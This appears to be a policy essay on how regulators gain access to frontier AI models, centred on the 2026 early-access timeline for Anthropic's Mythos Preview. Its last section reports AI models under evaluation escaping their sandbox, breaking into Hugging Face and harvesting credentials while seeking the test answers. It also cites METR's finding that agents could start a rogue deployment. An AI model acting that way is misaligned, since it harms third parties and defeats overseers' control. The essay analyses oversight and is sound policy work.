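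The theory also assumes that the regulator can take in everything it receives. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981), whose examples include a regulated firm and its regulator, considers a seller with *N* pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only *k* of them. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller shows the *k* most favourable. A developer with ten test results, facing an agency that can examine three, would choose the best three. The agency could infer only that the other seven were no better than the worst of the three it saw.

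Some claims take too much training to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to give a patient four years of medical school before explaining a contribution to ulcer research. He suggests warranties for cases where quality is hard to verify but a breakdown is easy to see, because a seller who knows the product is bad will not want to guarantee it. A developer could similarly promise to pay for damage that its model causes. This would be less reassuring for a catastrophe that could cost more than the company is worth, or for an attack that nobody can trace to a particular model.

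Silence must also have consequences for the developer. A regulator can assume the worst about a silent developer, but if it can't act on that assumption, the developer has little reason to disclose what it knows. The EU AI Office was in roughly that position before August 2026.

### The circularity in rules on internal deployment

A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its rules, then demands information, judges whether the company is complying, and enforces the rules if it is not. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal deployment. To show that a system falls under the rules, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training it, what it can do, and whether the company is using it. But the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the system falls under the rules.

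Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Energy Department request code, training data and the model itself from covered developers, but the department could not send a request to a company it did not know was covered. The bill would also ban deployment without compliance, but only once a system left the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law for years with a powerful internal system, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

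Regulators can probably identify the leading developers. Belfield notes that frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so regulators can concentrate on perhaps five to ten companies. He adds that this would change if developers found ways to train such models with much less computing power. New York will also require developers to identify themselves by registering.

Regulators still face the problem of knowing what to ask for. Kwon and Casper point out that a register of companies does not show which systems each company runs internally. A regulator that already has power over a company could start with an open question, such as which internal models are more capable than anything the company sells. The circularity is therefore most serious for companies the regulator does not know about and under laws that make the power to ask depend on facts about a particular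 system.

Rules can require developers to act first. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before they begin a frontier training run, when there is no model yet to argue about. Kwon and Casper discuss duties that begin when a system does important work or reaches sensitive infrastructure, but the regulator would depend on the company to say when that happens. They also consider applying the duties once a company has used a set total of computing power to run an internal system. That would be easier to verify, though computing power may be a poor guide to risk. Incident reports and whistleblower protection also help, but reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and whistleblowers have to recognise a problem and risk their careers.

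### What developers could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about models that do "privileged" work inside the company, meaning work that shapes its research, development or infrastructure. This category is broader than Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment and more useful here, because it would still cover a model like Mythos Preview after outside partners gained access.

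Full answers would tell a regulator how the internal models relate to the public ones and what share of the company's internal computing they receive. They would also show whether the models typically work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards, which uses it prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access. If developers will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

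- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the process for training frontier models a human expert reviews, and how

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The four items cover abilities and safeguards well and use in part, but a regulator would learn only indirectly that particular models exist. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had been running, but gave these questions lower priority. The number of active deployments might deserve higher priority for a regulator trying to work out what it does not know.

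Companies worry that such reports would expose trade secrets, such as where in the training process they use their own models. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public needs only a general summary, while regulators and trusted outside reviewers can receive the details through the secure channels that auditors already use. A company could also tell regulators about a new family of models immediately and the public a little later. Kwon and Casper similarly note that other high-stakes industries let regulators verify confidential information without publishing it. This is a convincing answer to the worry about competitors, if the agency can keep the information secret. But confidentiality does less to reassure a company that fears how the regulator itself will react, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it cannot remove that fear.

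Disclosure could also speed up the race between developers. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only normalised or summary figures and giving the rest to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because if regulators can see a sudden shift in a published summary, rivals might see it too, so the most sensitive figures probably belong only in the private reports.

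The proposal's main weakness is that a developer could understate its risks and nobody outside the company could check. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators could later use against them. This record deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the truth, which may take a long time if the model is never released outside the company.

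Giving outsiders access to companies' internal models makes it more likely that risks are discovered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers one month at the four companies that gave it such access. It examines whether AI agents working there could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. It also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not made it redact anything important to its conclusions. A regulator with only the companies' summaries could not have checked any of this.

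## Who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and when

METR could study four companies' internal models because the companies invited it. Most public bodies have to wait until a developer offers them a model, and this wait is best documented for Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026. Anthropic, government officials and reporters have given enough dates to establish roughly who had the model, in what form and when.

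### Three measures of early access

It matters how soon an organisation gets access to a model, how deeply it can examine the model, and how many others have access.

The access lag is the time from the first private use of a model outside its developer to the day a given public body can test it. If a bank starts using a model on March 20 and its supervisor can test it from May 19, the supervisor's lag is 60 days. The lag is negative if the public body starts testing before any outside company has the model. If the public body never gets the model, the lag keeps growing, even after a newer model arrives.

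Some testers see only a model's answers, while others can examine its safeguards, internal workings and training records. Some government testers have had fairly deep access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development, in non-public configurations and with data from its safety filters, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

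Breadth is the number of organisations that have the model. An agency that lacks the model misses more if two hundred companies use it than if five do, because more of the firms it oversees may be relying on it.

A public body can learn about a model promptly and still have to wait for access to it. The US Treasury knew about Mythos Preview by the day Anthropic announced it, but a week later it was still asking for access to the model.

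### The first users

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, 42 days before the announcement on April 7. Nobody has published the date when the first outsiders got access. Anthropic's system card says the company shared early versions with some "external pilot users". On April 7, *Project Glasswing* (2026) added that many of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". If "several" means at least three, and no outsider had the model before Anthropic's own staff, then outside use began between February 24 and March 17.

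April 7 is the only firm date, so the lags below are counted from that date. They understate the true lags by roughly 21 to 42 days.

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for letting chosen organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic named 12 launch members, including itself. The other 11 were the three largest cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom), three security or networking companies (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco), Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for all participants' use.

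JPMorgan was the only bank on the published list, but Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model internally by April 13, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* quotes Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, telling analysts that day, "We have the model".

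These companies were licensed to use the model only for cybersecurity, but the licence was unusually permissive in one respect. Anthropic used filters to detect misuse but not to block anything, so that trusted defenders could work freely. The partners could therefore see much more of the model's hacking ability than customers of the public Fable models can.

### The bank meeting of April 7

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting in Washington. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell is among the sources that date the meeting to April 7. According to a Reuters report carried by RTÉ, most of the chief executives were already in the city for other meetings, and this one was meant to ensure that they understood the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their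 systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reports that regulators classify every bank at the meeting as systemically important, meaning that its failure could damage the wider financial system.

Anthropic had briefed senior members of the US government before the release, and American financial officials knew enough to call this meeting on launch day. But there is no sign that anyone at the Treasury or the Fed had tested the model they were warning about. The meeting left no public record, so exactly what they told the banks is unknown. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation treats the lack of a record as a legal problem for the banks' directors.

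Administration officials also encouraged the banks to try Mythos on their own systems, helping to widen private access while the Treasury had none. On April 14, Semafor reported that the department was seeking the model to look for vulnerabilities.

Other countries quickly arranged their own meetings. Bloomberg reported that the Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's major banks on April 10 and that the Bank of England planned talks with bank and insurance executives.

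### Testing institutes and cyber-defence agencies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the quickest public body whose tests are on record. It published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* on April 13, six days after the announcement. It had almost certainly started testing before the announcement, because Anthropic describes tests of a pre-release version by unnamed outside partners, and the results closely resemble AISI's. In both accounts, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that no earlier model had completed, but failed in a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment.

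Even so, AISI may have received access later than some of the companies. Anthropic gave the institute the model in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If the month is right, some Glasswing partners had access about two weeks or more before AISI did.

AISI kept its access to Mythos Preview through the spring and had tested a newer version by May, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But in September, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for a later model, Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use at first.

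By April 21, the NSA was using Mythos Preview and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber-defence, had received only a briefing. Axios also reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials were negotiating access for more civilian agencies, and that the Treasury was still negotiating too. The NSA's access is surprising because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. According to CyberScoop, the department has since said it uses Mythos to find cyber vulnerabilities despite that designation.

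On May 7 and 8, Anthropic held more briefings for civilian agencies, this time with their chief information officers, on defending against attacks that use advanced AI (Washington Technology, *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, 2026). About a week later, company executives met with members of the House Homeland Security Committee.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview between about June 8 and June 11, roughly nine weeks after the announcement, judging by Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Even then, an official complained that the White House had not set clear parameters for how the agency should use it, so CISA probably couldn't do much with the model until later.

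### The EU's negotiation

The European Commission was in talks with Anthropic by April 17, when a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed discussions that covered models not yet released in Europe, Fortune (2026) reported. On May 6, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that "in our analysis of the model" it showed significant capabilities, according to IAPP. Her office still had no access to the model, so its analysis presumably relied on published results and on what Anthropic had told it.

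*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by May 11. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on May 28 to ask for access in person, according to *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (Bloomberg, 2026).

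Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed that weekend to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms and find a way to keep the model secure on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

The model on offer changed after ENISA got its invitation. At the time, Glasswing members were using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not intend to release generally, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Three days later, the US export controls barred every foreign national from both. The Commerce Department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, Kutler and Weldon report. Fable 5 then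 became available to the general public again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

On September 10, 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had its successor, Mythos 5, and was testing it. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) and several other reports name that version specifically. No public record shows that any EU body received Mythos Preview.

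ENISA was already a version behind, without access to Mythos 5.1, and its terms allow only defensive use, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. This omission matters, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out. If the configuration's filters block dangerous requests, ENISA's testers will learn less than the first Glasswing partners did.

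No public record shows that the AI Office itself could test either Mythos model. ENISA, which had access, does not enforce the AI Act, though its access is sometimes attributed to the act. The Office's legal powers began on August 2, about five weeks before ENISA's access became public. Those powers may have helped ENISA get access, but the Commission has not said whether they did.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster, within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The European agency could evidently take on a frontier model at short notice once a developer was willing. But OpenAI had already given it an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the two had probably settled the practical details.

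### The access lags in days

The table counts days from April 7. Most entries are upper limits, because they record when somebody reported a briefing or access, which may have come earlier. A dash means no public record gives a date.

| Organisation | Briefing or talks | Use of the model | Evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, for comparison | — | 0 or earlier | — |
| UK AISI | — | — | 6 or fewer |
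| CAISI | 14 or fewer | — | 14 or fewer, by press reports |
| NSA | — | 14 or fewer | — |
| US Treasury | 0 or earlier | Still negotiating on day 14 | — |
| Federal Reserve | 0 or earlier | — | — |
| CISA | 14 or fewer | About 62 to 65 | — |
| Financial Stability Board | About 42 or more | — | — |
| European Commission, including the AI Office | 10 or fewer | — | — |
| ENISA | — | — | Mythos Preview: —; Mythos 5: 156 or fewer |

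Counting the earlier private use, CISA waited between 83 and 107 days after the first outside companies had the model. ENISA's 156 days run from the announcement of one model to the arrival of another. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5 on June 9, its lag is at most 93 days. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) uses this shorter count. That count is fairer for measuring how long ENISA waited for Mythos 5, but it leaves out the nine weeks before the launch, when the EU had no Mythos model.

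The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from many countries, arranged only a briefing. Under an agreement reached in May, Anthropic would brief Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, on the threats that Mythos posed to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*. The board would probably also hear what the Glasswing companies had found. It has no examiners of its own to test banks' systems, so a good briefing may be most of what it could use.

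### US financial regulators

No public record shows that the SEC, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or any other US financial regulator had evaluation access to Mythos Preview. The Treasury asked for the model so that it could look for flaws in its own systems rather than assess what the model could do to a bank.

The best evidence about the Fed is a speech by its vice chair for supervision, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). It mentions the April meeting and the worries that banks of all sizes had about getting access, but it does not mention any testing by the Fed. Bowman gave the speech on April 27, when Goldman Sachs had been using the model for at least two weeks, and the Fed published it on May 1.

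Ten days after the Mythos announcement, the three bank supervisors also amended their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks should check the models they rely on. They made clear that it does not apply to generative AI. Bowman's reason was that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and she expected other risk-management practices to take its place. The change left examiners without a ready-made set of questions for a bank that was running Mythos.

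The Fed most likely knew Mythos through briefings and the banks. Bowman had an obvious occasion to mention direct experience of the model, even in general terms, and did not. A regulator may still have tested the model without saying so, perhaps by joining CAISI's tests, or officials may have passed on results in private. Bank examiners could also have asked JPMorgan or Goldman what they had found.

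British supervisors had a government testing institute that had examined the model by mid-April, but Kutler and Weldon report that at the end of May, Bailey said UK banks had still not worked out access. This was the opposite of the American arrangement, in which the banks under supervision had first-hand knowledge of the model.

Suppliers to the securities industry soon gained access too. Broadridge, whose technology many financial firms use, joined Glasswing in June to apply frontier models to its own systems.

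### The dispute over widening access

Anthropic cited security as its reason for limiting early access to a small group. It believed that no developer yet had safeguards good enough to let defenders use such a model while stopping attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within six to twelve months, so the owners of important software needed a head start on repairs.

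The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the number of users low, but a much weaker reason to leave out public bodies, since adding CISA to a group of about fifty would hardly have changed that risk. The omission is easier to understand given Glasswing's purpose. Anthropic was looking for organisations that could fix widely used software, so an agency that needed to know what the model could do but had little such software to fix was not an obvious candidate.

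Testers' skill may also have mattered. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers while minimizing leaks and bureaucracy. He said UK AISI had a proven record, whereas the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". That could explain why UK AISI came before the AI Office, although an office cannot build a record of testing models without access to them.

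Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic has described the decision to wait as its own. Both accounts could be true if the company had already made that decision and then told officials so.

In the following weeks, the White House blocked a proposal from Anthropic to add about 70 organisations. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, the White House objected that a model that can write attacks is dangerous to distribute, and that the secure facilities, access controls and monitoring for a larger group did not yet exist. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's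 security requirements first. This brought the total to roughly 200, four times the number in April. Anthropic estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told a conference in Rome on April 21 that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions". The Bundesbank then publicly urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model. Jim Zemlin, whose Linux Foundation was a Glasswing partner, similarly wanted security tools to be "evenly distributed" and worried that they would go to organisations with the most money and staff.

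The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, took nearly the opposite view, warning in April that immediate, broad access would itself be a systemic risk because banks could receive far more reports of flaws than their security teams could handle. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. By June, the company considered finding vulnerabilities the easy part, and checking, reporting and repairing them the bottleneck.

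Nagel's and FINMA's positions are closer than they seem. A bank could get the model on the same terms as its rivals and still start with a few systems, adding more as it completed repairs. Both were mainly concerned with banks that would run Mythos on their own software. A supervisor that tests the model on a replica doesn't create a backlog of urgent repairs at any bank, so FINMA's warning is a weak argument against giving FINMA the model.

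On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for one of three tiers of access. It also announced that Glasswing members would move into the Specialized Access tier. A regulator's security staff could presumably apply too, but only for help with security work.

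## Whether a lack of early access does harm

CISA waited about nine weeks after the announcement for Mythos Preview, and ENISA apparently never got that version. A wait does harm only if the public ends up worse off than it would have been had the agency tested the model sooner. Anyone who thinks it does has to defend four claims:

1. Some models have abilities that matter to public safety before general release.
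2. A public body's own tests reveal something that the developer's report does not.
3. The public body, or someone it informs, can act on the result in time.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost of granting access.

The argument needs all four. A brilliant test is worth nothing if nobody can act on the result.

### Dangerous abilities before general release

Much of the evidence about what Mythos Preview could do comes from the company that made it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its models turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in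 the evening for a way to run programs on somebody else's computer and had a complete exploit by the next morning.

A developer has commercial reasons to make its model sound powerful, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen sets of tests and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of the model.

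The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, so more searching could explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

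AI models' ability to write exploits is enough on its own to support the claim about public safety. In July, a model that OpenAI never meant to release helped break into another company's servers.

### What independent testing adds

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The second kind, a "cyber range", is a simulated network the model has to take over step by step. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. The model could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

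In May the institute published results for a newer version, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | — | 3 of 10 attempts |
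| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | — | No |

Anthropic's own claims concern real software, in which Carlini and colleagues report thousands of serious flaws. Their outside experts checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Hardly anyone else could check these claims in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details and instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its documents. The fingerprints let the company prove later that it had those documents in April, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaws are until it publishes the documents themselves.

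AISI did not verify those flaws either. It added a comparison of different developers' models on the same tasks and a more careful account of what the results meant. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. That qualification may be more useful to a bank supervisor than the 73% figure.

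The strongest objection is that AISI told the public little new, because Anthropic's system card had already reported very similar results from outside partners. But AISI was probably one of those partners. If so, the card included a public body's work, and the fair comparison is with the card Anthropic would have written without that work, which nobody has seen.

AISI's first results also understated the capabilities of the model that companies were using. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners received the stronger version on April 7, while AISI's results of April 13 evidently came from the earlier one. The improvement from three completed attempts to six could be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it is more capable. A public body with early access can therefore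 still be testing an older version than the one companies are using.

### Acting on the result in time

A small calculation shows when a test is worth having. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the agency has not prepared, the loss is 100 units. Preparing prevents that whole loss but always means losing 15 units. Without a test, the agency does better not to prepare, because its expected loss is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, less than the 15 it would lose by preparing.

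With a perfect test, the agency prepares only when the model is dangerous, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. The test is worth the difference, 8.5. Now suppose the test misses 40% of dangerous models, though it never raises a false alarm. The agency prepares for the 6% of models that are dangerous and fail the test, and suffers the full loss from the 4% that are dangerous and pass:

0.06 × 15 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.9

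Even this rather poor test is worth 5.1.

| Situation | Expected cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | — |
| Perfect test, in time | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Test that misses 40% of dangerous models, in time | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Perfect test, after half the loss has happened | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Perfect test, too late or with no power to act | 10 | 0 |

If the result arrives after half the loss has happened, the agency can still pay 15 to prevent the remaining 50. Once less than 15 is left to prevent, preparing is no longer worthwhile, so the test has no value.

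These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a test has value only if it changes a decision. This weakens the case for early access, because it is hard to find a decision in spring 2026 that a public body's own test changed. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep good logs, all of which was sound advice before the test. Bessent and Powell summoned the banks on the day of the announcement, apparently without a test of their own. If preparing cost only 2 in the example, the agency would prepare even without a test, and a perfect test would save just 1.8.

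A test matters more when preparing is expensive. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Making every bank repair its systems in days would be costly and might itself cause failures, so a supervisor would want good evidence before ordering it.

The supervisor would also need the power to order it. AISI has no such power, and the EU AI Office could not enforce its rules until August 2. If the AI Office had tested Mythos Preview in April and found something alarming, it could have tried to persuade Anthropic to act, but could not have forced it to. It could also have warned European bank supervisors, who can give orders to banks. The last row of the table therefore applies only if the tester has no power to act and cannot warn anyone who does.

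### False reassurance from a passed test

A model that passes an imperfect test may still be dangerous. In the example, 10% of models are dangerous. With the test that misses 40% of those, 94% of all models pass, and 4% of all models are dangerous and pass. A model that passes therefore has a 4 in 94 chance of being dangerous, or about 4.3%, down from 10% before the test.

An agency that understands this can't do worse on average by having the test, because it can always ignore the result. But an agency can do worse if its officials treat a pass as proof of safety. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, the agency would prepare in every case, at a cost of 15. If it runs the same flawed test and believes every pass, its expected cost rises to 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 100 = 24.5.

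AISI's experience with Cooling Tower shows how such a mistake could happen. In the April test, the model got stuck in the part of the simulation that consists of ordinary computers. AISI warned at the time that this did not show industrial systems were beyond the model, but a hurried reader might have concluded that they were. A few weeks later, the newer version completed the simulation. Testers can best guard against this mistake by stating what a test did not cover and which version they used, and by testing again when the version changes. They should also report how much effort they made, including any token limit, since AISI found that performance was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens.

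### The cost of granting access

Every new user of a dangerous model gives a thief another way to reach it. The risk depends on the form of access. If a tester only sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, a thief who steals the tester's password can use the model until somebody notices, whereas a thief who steals a tester's copy of the model can keep it for good. Suppose that access for one agency raises the chance of a theft by one percentage point, and that a theft does 100 units of harm on the scale of the earlier example. The expected harm is 1, well below the 5.1 that even the flawed test is worth. An agency with careless security, or a long list of agencies each holding a copy, could easily reverse that result.

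Tests can also go wrong. The Hugging Face intrusion began during an evaluation in which OpenAI had reduced safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Public testers need to do much the same, and a government institute with less money and fewer engineers than OpenAI could also lose control of a test. This risk deserves at least as much weight as theft, and it is a good reason to prefer a few well-equipped testing institutes to separate laboratories at every regulator.

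A more familiar objection is that government testing would cause delay. Palo Alto Networks, one of the Glasswing partners, reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems) in under three weeks. If partners had needed to wait for a government test, the flaws such work finds would have stayed open longer. But an agency can test a model while companies are already using it, so giving CISA the model in April would not have delayed JPMorgan's access. Delay is therefore a strong objection to rules that hold back release until the government has finished testing, but a weak one to giving public bodies access at the same time as the early users.

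### The private warning to the banks

Critics of the slow official response in spring 2026 worried about how officials passed on what they knew, as well as about the risk of an attack. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by Cornell Law School master's student Ovais Rehman Shah in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises the April 7 meeting in Washington. By his account, the heads of Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America attended, while JPMorgan's chief executive was invited but could not. The executives received a warning from two of the country's most senior financial officials but no written guidance on how to act on it.

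Shah expects legal trouble if one of these banks later suffers a serious attack. Directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must maintain a system that picks up serious warnings, and must act on those warnings. Shareholders could argue that the board ignored one. The bank's lawyers would have no record to help them judge whether its disclosures to investors under the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule were still adequate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unreasonably poor security, could argue that the bank had known more about the risk than most companies. In each case, both sides would have to reconstruct what Bessent and Powell said.

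He proposes that CISA, the Treasury and the bank supervisors jointly issue guidance on what justifies such a meeting and who must attend. One justification would be a credible technical assessment that a model far exceeds earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws. Major energy and healthcare organisations would have to attend, as well as banks. The agencies would send attendees a confidential written summary, and each organisation would pass it to its board's risk committee and document its response.

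Officials may prefer to leave no record, because courts can demand documents and a written warning can restrict an agency later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already working out what the warning required, and the agencies cannot correct an interpretation they never see. This is a good answer, although a written summary could also hurt a bank in court by proving what it knew.

His procedure does less for organisations that were not invited. A confidential summary for those present would still leave smaller banks relying on press reports, and a short public notice would serve them better. Officials did not need to test Mythos Preview to publish one. They could have used Anthropic's announcement from the same day and added AISI's results a week later. The selective warning resulted more from a choice about procedure than from a lack of access. The lawsuits Shah describes are predictions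 about what could follow an attack.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, several AI models attacked a real company while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The test environment should have had no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

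OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that shows how late the developer itself understood what was happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the next incident did not realise how significant this was.
- On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected software and resumed testing.
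- From July 11, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and other credentials.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on July 21.

In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes a Commission official who said on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". This contradicts Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post, though he may have been describing how he and other members of Parliament found out. In any case, OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, so it cannot have told the Commission about it much more than a day before the announcement.

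That day probably made no difference, because the break-in at Hugging Face was already over. The real opportunity came in late May. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access during training, its leaders might have looked harder at what the internal team had seen. A regulator might also have asked useful questions, though it too could easily have missed the significance.

The kind of early access the Glasswing partners had would not have helped. The main model had no users outside OpenAI, so a regulator with the same access as the best-placed bank would have had nothing to test. To find the problem in time, an outsider would have needed to see internal research models and the systems OpenAI used to contain them.

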